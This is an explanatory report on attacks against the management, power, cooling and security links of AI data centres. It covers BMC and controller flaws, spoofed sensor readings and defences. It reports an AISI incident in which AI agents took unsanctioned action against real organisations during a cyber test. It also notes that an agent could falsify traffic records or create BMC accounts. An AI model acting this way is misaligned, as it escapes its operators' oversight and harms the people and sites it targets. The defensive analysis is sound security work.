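# Protecting Management, Security-System and Facility-Control Links in AI Data Centres

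## The links in an AI data centre and what each carries

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses the computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. Its servers stand in tall racks and differ from ordinary ones mainly because each holds several AI chips, processors that do the arithmetic of neural networks very fast. The largest clusters contain hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Many chips work on one model at once, and they exchange partial results over the compute fabric, a high-speed network inside the halls. Storage systems nearby hold the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies that a training run saves so that it can restart after a fault. They also hold the model weights, the learned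 numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

The rest of the site powers and cools the racks. Transformers and switchgear bring in electricity from the grid, batteries and generators supply it during an outage, and pumps, chillers and valves remove heat using air or liquid. Large AI sites often need power on the scale of gigawatts, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Nearly all of that power becomes heat, so a cooling failure can force the chips to slow down or switch off within minutes. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) notes that a cooling failure can also destroy hardware.

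The other links carry the instructions this machinery needs and let people monitor it. A link is any cable or radio path over which two machines exchange signals.

### The links besides the compute fabric

Ordinary administration traffic comes from the daily work of running the computers. Engineers log in, install software, change configurations and submit jobs to a scheduler, the program that decides which chips run what and when. Source code and internal messages cross the same network, and they can reveal the methods a company uses to build its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the US research organisation RAND, describes these methods as spread over code, documentation, communications and experimental systems, and some would fit into a brief conversation. American Security Project warns that attackers who manipulate the scheduler could make one facility's power demand jump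 or drop by more than 100 megawatts, enough to threaten cascading failures on the grid outside.

The out-of-band management network is separate from the main network and lets operators administer servers and switches even when their main systems are down. In each server, it connects to a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main board that can remotely switch the server on or off and reinstall its software. IAPS identifies both this network and the main one as routes by which stolen weights could leave. An operator who monitors only the main network would miss a transfer over the management network. Even a modest one-gigabit management port can transfer a terabyte in a little over two hours, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) assumes that a leading model's weights take up terabytes.

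Facility controls belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that sense or control physical equipment. Controllers read temperatures, pressures and currents and send commands to pumps, valves and breakers, while a building management system (BMS) supervises the cooling and ventilation. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official now at the consultancy FTI, calls this layer overlooked and says that whoever compromised it could essentially shut down all the computers. He sells advice on such risks, but the computers do depend on the power and cooling that these systems control. The controls often have a different owner from the servers. A company that rents part of a building may manage its own machines but have no control over the chillers. Bloomberg Government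 notes that companies that share a facility also share the responsibility when something goes wrong.

Door, camera and alarm lines connect card readers to the server that controls whether doors unlock, cameras to recorders, and intrusion, smoke and leak sensors to a guard room. Designers have to decide in advance whether a door stays locked or unlocks when its line fails, because a locked door may keep out the engineers who could fix the fault, while an unlocked one lets anybody in.

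Telemetry is the measurements and records that machines send to monitoring systems, such as chip temperatures, power draw, error counts, logins and traffic volumes. Together with job schedules and configurations, it makes up the site's operational data. Operators use telemetry to find both failing parts and intruders, which gives an intruder a motive to tamper with it.

Time signals come from a few clocks on site, which get the time from satellites or off-site servers and pass it to every other machine. Machines use the time to check whether logins and security certificates have expired, and investigators need the clocks to agree so they can put events from different logs in order.

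The makers of chillers, generators, storage and servers use remote access to diagnose and repair their products. These connections reach deep into the plant, and their security depends partly on security at the supplier's own offices. IAPS counts weaknesses for which several vendors and providers share responsibility among the most urgent to fix, and remote maintenance fits that description well.

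Cables between buildings and sites carry a mix of all the traffic described above. Cables between buildings may stay inside the fence, but those between sites run through ducts and along roads or railways, where the data centre's guards never go, and often belong to a telecommunications carrier. When an operator spreads one training run over several buildings, these cables also carry part of the compute fabric's traffic.

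### What an intruder can do to a link

Security engineers describe what a link needs in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only the intended parties can read the data. Integrity means that the data arrive unaltered and come from the stated sender. Availability means that the data arrive when needed.

An intruder can breach confidentiality by listening to a link, for example through a tap, which is a device or connection that copies the signal on a cable without the owner's consent. A tap can do this without changing any messages, so the traffic itself may show no sign of it.

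An intruder can attack a link's integrity by altering messages in transit or injecting new ones. Injection doesn't always require forgery. On a link without replay protection, an intruder may be able to record a genuine "open valve" command and resend it the next day to open the valve again. An intruder can attack availability by delaying traffic or cutting it off, including by physically severing the cable.

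Link encryption encrypts all traffic on one cable or hop, usually with a check that detects altered data. It therefore stops a listener from reading the content and prevents most injection. It does not prevent an attacker from cutting the link, and in one respect it makes communication easier to cut off, because a receiver that discards every damaged message will receive nothing if an attacker damages them all. It also does not protect time signals against delay. A receiving clock has to estimate how long a message took to arrive, so an attacker can set the clock wrong by delaying a genuine message without altering it.

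The relative importance of the three properties varies by link. A command to a coolant valve needs strong integrity protection but little secrecy. For model weights being sent to storage, secrecy matters more than availability, because a leak is permanent while an interruption usually causes a delay of hours.

| Link | What it carries | What a listener learns | What an injector could cause | What a cut stops |
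|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute fabric and storage network | Weights, training data, partial results | The model itself | A subtly damaged model, spoiled checkpoints | Training or service, almost at once |
| Ordinary administration | Logins, code, configurations, job requests | Design secrets and the layout of the systems | Unauthorised jobs or software, swings in power demand | New jobs and changes; running jobs may continue |
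| Out-of-band management network | Power, console and reinstall commands | Inventory of servers; passwords, if unencrypted | Servers switched off or loaded with hostile software | Remote repair, when the main network may already be down |
| Facility controls | Sensor readings, commands to pumps, valves and breakers | Cooling and power layout, current load | Overheating behind normal-looking readings, loss of power | Central supervision; local controllers may carry on |
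| Doors, cameras and alarms | Card checks, video, alarm signals | Staff routines and gaps in the guards' view | Opened doors, old video shown as live, false alarms | Central door control, guards' view of the site |
| Telemetry and logs | Temperatures, power draw, errors, logins | How busy the site is and roughly at what | Hidden faults, forged or missing traces of an intrusion | Operators' view of faults and intruders |
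| Time signals | The current time | Almost nothing | Failed logins, rejected certificates, misordered logs | Nothing at first; clocks then drift apart |
| Suppliers' remote access | Diagnostics, updates, repair commands | Equipment types, software versions, known faults | Hostile updates or commands to the plant | Outside support, perhaps during a breakdown |
| Cables between buildings and sites | Any of the above, in bulk | Unencrypted content, plus volume and timing | Whatever injection could cause on the links inside | Traffic between sites and any training run that spans them |

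### Who might attack

An AI data centre is a natural target for extortion, even by criminals with no interest in AI, because downtime is very expensive.

Insiders already have a badge or password, which outside attackers must first obtain. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches are five times as frequent as breaches from outside. These surveys can count only detected breaches, so the ratio is approximate. According to the same report, no US federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre.

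States can combine all of these routes and wait for years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest argument that they would use them for sabotage as well as spying. The paper argues that if one state raced towards AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, it would endanger every other state if it lost control of the system and could dominate them if it kept control. Its rivals would therefore have reason to disable the project before it finished.

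An AI data centre also looks easier to disable than to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one out of reach of missiles, deep underground, would take three to five times as long as usual, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. They expect attacks to escalate from espionage to covert tampering with training, and then to open cyberattacks on chip cooling or nearby power plants. Missile strikes would come after that, but they think these would probably be unnecessary. Each state would foresee this escalation and hold back. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction.

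That last step is the weakest. Deterrence works only if the victim can tell that somebody attacked. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks, and a laboratory that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix the bug and try again. Their precedent, the Stuxnet malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges through their control systems, shows that a state was willing to sabotage by this route, but not that the target gave up. Anyone protecting a data centre needs only the more modest claim that some states would have both the motive and the means to interfere with its cooling and power, which holds even if the theory of deterrence fails.

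The theory is also in tension with defending data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection against the theft of weights, to keep them from terrorists, but they advise states against fortifying huge data centres, because an invulnerable project would unsettle its rivals. They have missiles and deep bunkers in mind, and leave open whether a well-protected cooling network would count as a fortification.

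There is already evidence that attackers have prepared to disrupt the utilities data centres depend on. The American Security Project reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found in February 2024 that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years, in order to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The group responsible, Volt Typhoon, spent ten months inside the electricity and water utility of Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts.

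The remaining attacker is an AI system running on the site, which starts out inside the network with computing power available to it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traced them to AI agents that had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. The agents used internet access that AISI had given them, and AISI had also switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) counts the episode as one of several across the sector in which agents did things their operators had not intended. Neither account mentions facility controls, but AISI discovered the agents' actions through a record of traffic, the sort of record a capable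 system would have reason to falsify.

AI also strengthens human attackers. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. By spring 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack focused on operational technology in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In December 2026 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened test network in every completed run, though the models' safeguards were off and the network had no human defenders. The faster model did so at a median cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

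### RAND's five security levels

Attackers this unequal call for different amounts of protection, and RAND proposed a scale in 2024 that much of the field has since borrowed. It defines each level by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who try the same trick on everyone.
- SL2: professional hackers making a moderate effort or choosing targets by opportunity.
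- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations with ample resources, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the top nations can run more than 100 times a year.
- SL5: most of the top-priority operations by the most capable states, of which there are only a handful.

RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum for each level. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND calls the lists benchmarks, and its experts agreed less about each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. Companies don't publish which level they have reached, but a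 speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

RAND's scale measures only protection against the theft of model weights. Its 38 routes of attack include eavesdropping and wiretaps, but it expressly excludes the integrity and availability of AI systems. A site could therefore merit a high level on it and still lose weeks of training to an intruder who reached its chillers.

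### Whether it has happened

The accounts by IAPS, American Security Project, Brookings and Bloomberg Government describe no confirmed case of anyone using these links to steal weights from an AI data centre or sabotage one. The most serious attack they describe took place on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. American Security Project calls it the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centres. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged the structures and interrupted the power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. RAND, citing press reports on Meta and Mistral, counts at least one leading model, arguably two, whose weights leaked permanently. In both cases the leaked copies came from outsiders who had received them legitimately.

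The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety. American Security Project notes that there is no general duty to report intrusions and that operators rarely disclose them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. IAPS recounts that when an intruder broke into OpenAI in 2023, the company decided that the attacker was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government, and did not tell the authorities.

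## Server management links: a 2025 flaw in remote-control chips

Intruders have already attacked the controllers on out-of-band management networks, though no such attack on an AI data centre is publicly known. In June 2025 CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in a widely used make of baseboard management controller. The flaw let anyone who could send the controller a message take control of its server.

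### The computer inside the server

A BMC is a complete computer inside a server. *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference (Moore, 2026), describes it as having its own processor, memory, flash storage, operating system and user accounts. It runs on standby power, which is available whenever the server has mains electricity, so it starts before the server's main processor and keeps running after the server shuts down. An administrator who logs in to it from another building can see the server's screen, send it keystrokes, choose what it starts from, and replace the server's firmware, the built-in software that runs before any operating system.

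Reinstalling the server's operating system or replacing its disk does not remove an intruder from the BMC, because the BMC keeps its software and accounts on a separate flash chip. Even a firmware update can fail, because the BMC itself reports which version it is running, and a compromised one can report a false version. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware that researchers found on HPE's controllers in 2021, which faked firmware upgrades and remained installed.

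The BMC connects to the network through either a dedicated port or a shared one. A dedicated port has its own cable, which can lead to a separate management network. A shared port sends the BMC's traffic over the server's ordinary cable, to a switch whose rules were written only for the server. Some boards support both, and an administrator can change between them with a command, so a network that looks separate on a diagram may not be. With either port, the server also has an internal connection to its BMC that doesn't pass through a switch.

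Administrators' software talks to a BMC mainly through two interfaces, the older Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) and the newer Redfish, which uses the same kind of requests as a website. Researchers have known about a weakness in IPMI 2.0 since 2013. Before anyone has logged in, the BMC answers a connection attempt with a value computed from the account's password, and an attacker can test guesses against that value for as long as they like. The specification requires this reply, so a maker cannot remove it and still conform. Moore scanned the public internet in 2026 and found 24,129 machines that still gave it, 59 per cent of those that answered IPMI at all. A long random password makes guessing impractical, but only turning IPMI off removes the weakness completely.

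### The AMI flaw

AMI writes MegaRAC, BMC software that more than a dozen server makers build into their products. In March 2025, the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, listed in a public catalogue of flaws as CVE-2024-54085. MegaRAC could accept Redfish requests without a password if they came from the BMC's own server over the internal connection. But it judged where a request came from by a label that the sender could forge, so an attacker on the network could pose as the server.

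Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that the company's researchers used the flaw to create an administrator account on an HPE Cray XD670 running the latest firmware. Eclypsium had reported a similar flaw in 2023, which AMI's patch fixed. Eclypsium could not tell whether the new flaw came from an incomplete repair or some other change.

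Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in products from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack, though it checked ASRock Rack's only by reading the code. The Stack later listed Lenovo, Gigabyte, NetApp and Siemens as well. The flaw also affected storage equipment. NetApp (2025) found it in the controllers of some of its StorageGRID appliances, while others were unaffected because they ran different firmware versions.

Eclypsium's search found roughly 1,000 potentially vulnerable controllers on the public internet. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) reported 4,110 exposed MegaRAC devices. The higher figure does not necessarily mean that exposure had grown, because Censys, an internet-scanning company, inferred the make from security certificates and could not tell which devices had the fix. Both figures are weak evidence about AI data centres, whose operators should keep their BMCs off the internet anyway. That precaution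 does little against an intruder who is already inside the network. Eclypsium rated the flaw's severity at 10.0 out of 10 for an exposed controller and 9.4 where an attacker must first reach a neighbouring network.

Patching was slow because each server maker had to build and publish its own update after AMI disclosed the flaw and gave them the repair on 11 March. GIGABYTE's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) appeared more than six weeks later, on 25 April. It lists 12.61.35 as the repaired version for one family of boards, whereas AMI's own repaired release is 12.7, so an operator who checked only AMI's number could misjudge whether a machine was patched. In late June, GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*, a repost of a Network World report, described companies as still waiting for some makers' patches. Installing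 the update also required taking servers out of service, which loses computing time in a busy training cluster. New servers can reintroduce the flaw, since Eclypsium warns that they almost always arrive with old firmware.

On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA's notice names no attackers or victims, so the listing shows that attacks occurred but not how many or why. Federal civilian agencies had until 16 July to apply the fix, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US government's record of the flaw. CISA could only urge private companies to do the same.

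### Flaws in other controllers

Servers built for AI contain further management controllers below the BMC, including one on NVIDIA's HGX boards, which carry eight AI chips. A notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council warned that on the Hopper generation of these boards, an intruder who already controlled the BMC could become administrator of this second controller. NVIDIA fixed this in firmware version 1.6.0, and later fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-23337, in its GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. AMD's MI300X accelerators also had flaws in their management controller that could interrupt service or corrupt data, according to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025). An intruder can use the two NVIDIA flaws only after breaking into the BMC, but they bring the intruder closer to the chips that hold the model.

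Like AMI, Cisco has shipped products with faulty login checks. *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Cisco fixed ten flaws in its own servers' controllers in April 2026. According to Cisco, the worst let a remote attacker become administrator without logging in, because the controller mishandled password-change requests.

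More such flaws probably remain. Moore and his collaborators used AI models to take apart 282 versions of firmware from 40 makers. He counts 123 confirmed findings and 35 draft advisories for eight of the makers. These are his own counts, and a draft advisory does not mean that the maker has acknowledged the flaw. But the work took weeks rather than years, and attackers can use AI models in the same way.

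### What an intruder could steal

The best evidence on theft comes from NVIDIA researchers, who attacked a copy of AMI's firmware without access to its source code and first presented the results in 2023. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws and nine working exploits.

The researchers first read the BMC's full list of user passwords, which were encrypted but stored beside their keys. IPMI requires the BMC to store passwords in recoverable form, because it needs the actual password to compute its replies. Moore found that Supermicro builds a single encryption key into its firmware for all the machines concerned, while Lenovo stores a separate key for each board in a protected chip. If an operator sets the same BMC password on every server, an attacker who steals one list can log in to them all.

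The team then moved from the BMC to the server. Using the remote keyboard and screen, they changed the server's start-up settings and opened a command line without needing any of its passwords. Secure Boot, which checks that only approved software starts, was off on that machine, but they confirmed that the BMC could disable it. The disk was unencrypted and held leftover firmware images, which they copied and studied. An intruder who steals a boot image, the copy of the software from which a server starts, can likewise learn the configuration of every machine that uses it and any passwords left inside.

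Encrypting the disk would have made this harder but might not have been enough, because some older HPE and Dell controllers could read part of the server's main memory without the operating system detecting it. In 2019 researchers used this access to recover the NotPetya ransomware's keys from a locked HPE server.

Nobody in these cases took model weights. A large model may be spread over so many servers that each holds only a fragment. But an intruder who controls one server gains its access to storage, which may hold complete checkpoints, and can send copies out through the management port.

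### What an intruder could break

Sabotage takes fewer steps, since switching servers off is part of a BMC's job. Eclypsium warns that an intruder could use one BMC to send commands to every other BMC on the same part of the management network, forcing the servers to restart endlessly. Staff could not stop the cycle remotely and might have to work on each machine in person. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, and its warning describes a possible attack rather than an observed one. The scenario is still plausible in an AI cluster, where thousands of servers may be nearly identical and share the same flaw. A sudden mass power-off would also cause the kind of drop in electricity demand that the American Security Project fears from a manipulated scheduler.

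An intruder who controls a BMC could do longer-lasting damage by overwriting its firmware or the server's, leaving the machine unable to start until someone reprograms or replaces the affected part. Eclypsium adds that commands to raise the voltage could destroy components. Switching to a second site may not help, because a provider's fallback data centres can contain the same faulty software, as Eclypsium noted of AMI's 2023 flaws.

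Changed settings are harder to notice. An intruder could switch off Secure Boot and come back months later, or restart a few servers a day. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write that a training run may depend on all its servers at once, and the failure of one can halt weeks of work. They also observe that hardware in such clusters fails daily, sometimes hourly. Staff could easily mistake slow sabotage for faulty parts. Checkpoints limit the loss from each stoppage, but only if the intruder has left them intact.

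### What the standards offer

Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres, because firmware runs with high privileges beneath the usual security software and survives a reinstallation. Drawing on NVIDIA's research, they list the risks of BMCs as leaked credentials, insecure interfaces, memory faults and the route to the host. They say a successful BMC attack also gives an attacker a way to reach the server's start-up firmware.

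The draft's remedies are less specific than its description of the problem. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, which means checking every user and device at every request, even inside the network, and a hardware root of trust, a component that nobody can alter and that verifies other software before it runs. They give no instructions for applying either to BMCs, such as turning off IPMI or separating controllers from one another. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves power and cooling controls to another project. NIST took comments on this first public version until 25 September 2026, and Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for later guidelines.

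*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares existing standards with the needs of a site that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It considers widely used standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, sound for the ordinary data centres they were written for. In a training cluster, however, BMCs, firmware updates, job orchestration and control of the compute fabric together form a management plane. A break-in at one point in that plane can spread across the whole cluster, a scale of damage the usual standards do not account for.

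The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that operators treat the management plane as Tier 0, the class for systems whose compromise gives control of everything else. Operators would isolate it, monitor it where possible, harden every path to the BMCs and vet the firmware's suppliers. The Foundation proposes adding these requirements to SP 800-53 instead of writing a new standard. That seems sensible, because operators already had advice on BMCs. The US government warned about IPMI in 2013, and CISA and the National Security Agency issued guidance on hardening BMCs in June 2023. Yet thousands of controllers were still on the open internet when the AMI flaw emerged. A standard that auditors check would at least require someone at each site to take responsibility for BMCs. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) warns that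 otherwise neither the infrastructure team nor the security team may do so.

### How far the defences go

InfoQ, NVIDIA and Eclypsium all advise operators to keep BMCs on a restricted management network, which keeps out attackers who have only an internet connection. But if that network shares switches with the main network and only configuration separates them, anyone who controls the switches can connect the two. If the networks share credentials, an intruder who steals an administrator's password on the main network can also log in to the management network. Closing both gaps requires separate switches and separate accounts, which cost money and give staff a second network to maintain.

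Even then, every server remains a bridge, because it sits on the main network and has an internal connection to its BMC. Moore shows that on some designs, software with full control of the server can add BMC accounts without a BMC password. An AI agent with such control could use this route, and Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among the possible insiders. Some firmware can filter commands sent over the internal connection, but operators have to turn the filter on in the OpenBMC software that Moore examined.

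If an insider is already on the management network, operators can still limit what that person reaches by configuring the switches so that each BMC can communicate only with a few administrators' machines, not with other BMCs. This would contain the spread that Eclypsium describes, unless the insider works at one of those machines.

Device certificates let each machine prove its identity cryptographically, so a laptop plugged into a spare port cannot pose as an administrator's workstation. They might have blocked the AMI flaw, but only if the BMC had checked the connecting machine's certificate before the faulty code read the request. NVIDIA's researchers found another flaw that an attacker could trigger during the login attempt, so it matters whether the BMC checks the certificate before it handles the login. A hijacked BMC still has its genuine certificate, so other machines will continue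 to accept it.

Signed firmware carries the maker's cryptographic signature, and the BMC rejects anything without one. This blocks software such as iLOBleed from installing itself as an update, provided that the check works. With measured firmware, a protected chip also records a fingerprint of the software that actually started, and another machine compares it with the expected value. This comparison would expose a BMC that reports a false version. But the AMI flaw was in genuine firmware, which would have passed both checks. An intruder can also add an account or cut the power without altering any firmware.

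Many operators could also route administrators through a gateway that records everything they do. The recording deters insiders and helps investigators, but it will not stop a mass power-off that takes seconds. It also misses anyone who reaches a BMC directly. An attacker exploiting the IPMI weakness never completes a login, so there may be no session to record. Eclypsium and NVIDIA advise monitoring the BMCs for new accounts and changed settings, and those logs are more useful if each BMC sends them elsewhere immediately, before an intruder can edit them.

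Two-person approval is the most direct defence against a lone insider. Guo and Tomlinson want a technical mechanism that requires human approval for critical actions. Their example is the release of a model, but the same rule could cover firmware updates and any command that shuts down many servers. It fails if the two people collude or if the second approves without checking the request, and it can delay an urgent repair. It also has to be enforced outside the BMC, which ordinarily accepts commands from a single administrator. One solution is to store the BMC passwords only in the gateway and set it to act only after a second person approves. An attacker who exploits a flaw like AMI's can still bypass the gateway, because the flaw requires no password. The gateway also becomes the most valuable target on the management network, and an insider who maintains it may be able to switch off the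 second approval.

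## Power and cooling controls: flaws reported in 2026

An intruder can stop a server without reaching it by attacking the equipment that cools and powers it. In June 2026 Claroty, a company that sells protection for industrial equipment, described flaws in two products that data centres use. *Turning Up the Heat Hacking Trane HVAC Controllers* covers a cooling controller, and *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers* covers a network card for backup power units. Both makers had already released fixes, and the official advisories record no attack that used the flaws. Four months after Claroty's reports, attackers took control of the refrigeration controllers of about 700 French shops in one night. No data centre was among the reported victims, but server halls depend on controls similar to those used for supermarket freezers.

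### How a cooling loop works

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through metal plates on the chips, picks up their heat and carries it to a heat exchanger. There the heat passes into the building's water, and chillers or cooling towers release it outdoors.

A control loop keeps the coolant at the setpoint, the temperature that the operators have chosen. A sensor measures the coolant's temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the setpoint. If the coolant is too warm, the controller opens a valve wider or speeds up a pump, then adjusts again based on new readings. Operators can monitor the loop and change the setpoint on a screen, usually part of the BMS. The loop can run without the screen, but most of what the operators know about the plant comes from the same sensors and controllers.

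Much of this equipment communicates over Modbus, developed for factory automation in 1979, or BACnet, which heating and ventilation engineers published in 1995. A basic Modbus command contains little more than a device's address, a code for the action and a value. It has no field for a password or signature, so a pump controller cannot distinguish the operator's workstation from another computer. On older serial cables, each message also carries a checksum, which detects errors caused by electrical noise but doesn't prevent forgery, because a forger can compute a correct checksum. BACnet presents each device as a list of objects, such as a temperature or a valve position. Other devices can read and often change these objects, and BACnet in its common form doesn't verify who sent the request.

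The protocols' designers assumed a closed network on which every device was trustworthy. Many buildings still use these protocols but no longer have such a network. CNews' *34% систем управления инфраструктурой ЦОД работают на устаревших прошивках* (2026), a Russian trade report, gives figures from the security company Informzashchita for 66,395 building management systems. About 84 per cent used insecure protocols and 34 per cent ran outdated firmware. Informzashchita sells security services, and its sample may not resemble new AI sites, but the 84 per cent figure is consistent with the protocols' age.

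An intruder who takes over one controller can exploit this trust to command everything behind it. McAfee's researchers did this in 2019 with a Delta Controls building manager, according to Computer Weekly's *McAfee warns of serious security flaw in building controller*. They used a software flaw to take over the manager, then replayed control messages to the attached equipment. This let them operate every category of device the manager supported.

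### The Trane controller

Trane's Tracer SC+ controller supervises heating, ventilation and cooling equipment across a building. Claroty found five flaws in it, the most serious of which gave an intruder full control of the controller. Trane had built in a remote login for its own engineers, who had to answer a challenge from the controller. The correct answer didn't depend on a secret, so anyone who knew the method could work it out.

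Claroty writes that the flaws could give an outsider complete control of a critical building system. This login flaw could do so only where someone has turned on remote login, which is off by default. In *Trane Tracer SC, Tracer SC+, and Tracer Concierge* (2026), CISA scores the flaw at 8.1 out of 10 and rates the attack as highly complex.

Attackers could exploit two other flaws without logging in. The first let anyone who could reach the controller's web server crash the program that handles both web and BACnet traffic. Smaller controllers might keep the plant running, but operators could lose their central view of it. The second exposed serial numbers, floor plans and lists of connected equipment. Claroty says it also let an intruder communicate with the connected devices. CISA's score of 5.8 reflects only the loss of information, so it is too low if Claroty is right.

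The last two flaws were that controllers around the world shared the same passwords for Trane's online services and the same encryption keys. Someone who extracted them from one controller could use them against others. CISA records that Trane tightened its cloud security to address the passwords and told customers about further controls for the keys.

Trane released version 6.3 on 1 March 2026, and CISA published its advisory on 12 March. Operators had about three months to update before Claroty explained the flaws in detail. Claroty's report gives the limit for affected versions as 5.20.1362 in one place and 6.2 in another. CISA's range is wider and more precise, and an operator who relied on Claroty's lower number could leave a vulnerable controller in service.

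| Product | Affected versions, according to CISA | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Trane Tracer SC+ | Before 6.3.2310 | 6.30.2313 |
| Trane Tracer Concierge | Before 6.3.2310 | CISA names only the SC+ upgrade |
| Trane Tracer SC, the older model | Before 4.4 Service Pack 7 | CISA names only the SC+ upgrade |
| Vertiv Liebert IS-UNITY | 8.4.1.0 and earlier | 8.4.3.1_00160 |
| Vertiv Liebert RDU101 | 1.9.0.0 and earlier | 1.9.1.2_0000001 |

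### The Vertiv network cards

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the grid and the servers and switches to batteries when the grid fails. Vertiv sells cards that connect its UPS units to a network so staff can monitor and control them remotely. Claroty found that an intruder could bypass the card's login and replace the password by uploading new settings. The intruder could then switch off the UPS's output, cutting power to everything it feeds. A second flaw let anyone logged in to the card run their own programs on it, and an intruder could use the first flaw to log in.

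Claroty's researchers demonstrated the login bypass on a second-hand card without a UPS, which the project could not afford. They write that they could shut off connected devices, but their published test shows only a password change and a login. Their claim that one flaw could affect an entire data centre depends on the site. Many data centres feed each server from two separate power paths, and an intruder would have to switch off both. This is easier if both paths use the same UPS model with the same unpatched card.

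CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* had listed both flaws a year earlier, on 20 May 2025, with a score of 9.8 each, and named the fixed versions. The headline of TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption* mentions hackers targeting data-centre equipment, but the article describes only the researchers' findings.

### False commands and false readings

If an intruder closes the valve that supplies cold water to a row of racks, the coolant warms and the sensor reading triggers an alarm. The false command may do harm quickly, but staff at least know that something is wrong.

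Suppose the intruder changes the sensor's reading to 25 °C when the coolant is at 45 °C. The controller leaves the valve as it is, or closes it slightly to save energy. Its log shows a correct response to the reading it received, and the operators' screen also shows 25 °C. The operators may learn of the fault only when servers slow down, and may then investigate the servers first. A smaller error could go unnoticed for months while the hardware runs hotter than it should.

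Disabling the alarms has a similar effect and takes less skill. According to CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a French government notice, the attackers of 11–12 October 2026 changed the defrost settings of refrigeration equipment to high temperatures. Large quantities of stock spoiled, and at least 15 sites had fires. The attackers also switched off the high-temperature alerts, according to CBS News' *Iran behind France grocery store refrigerator and freezer hacks, prosecutor says*.

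France attributes the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran denies it, and nobody has established who carried out the later attacks elsewhere in Europe, according to The Indian Express' *How hackers took control of supermarket fridges across Europe*. UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*, citing Ars Technica, reports that computers linked to the group also searched for industrial equipment over Modbus.

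Fuel-tank gauges are a comparable weak point in backup power. In June 2026 CISA and seven other US agencies warned that intruders had broken into these gauges and changed their settings. The agencies said this kind of access could let intruders hide the true fuel level and disable alerts. They did not name data centres among the victims, but a site that relies on diesel generators needs to know whether its tanks are full before the grid fails.

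Stuxnet is the precedent for sabotage hidden by false readings. It changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the control room received readings recorded during normal operation. Engineers saw centrifuges fail without an obvious cause, and outside researchers identified the malware only in 2010. The operation required a state's resources and close knowledge of one plant. Sabotaging an AI data centre might take less preparation for each target, because companies often repeat the same design from hall to hall.

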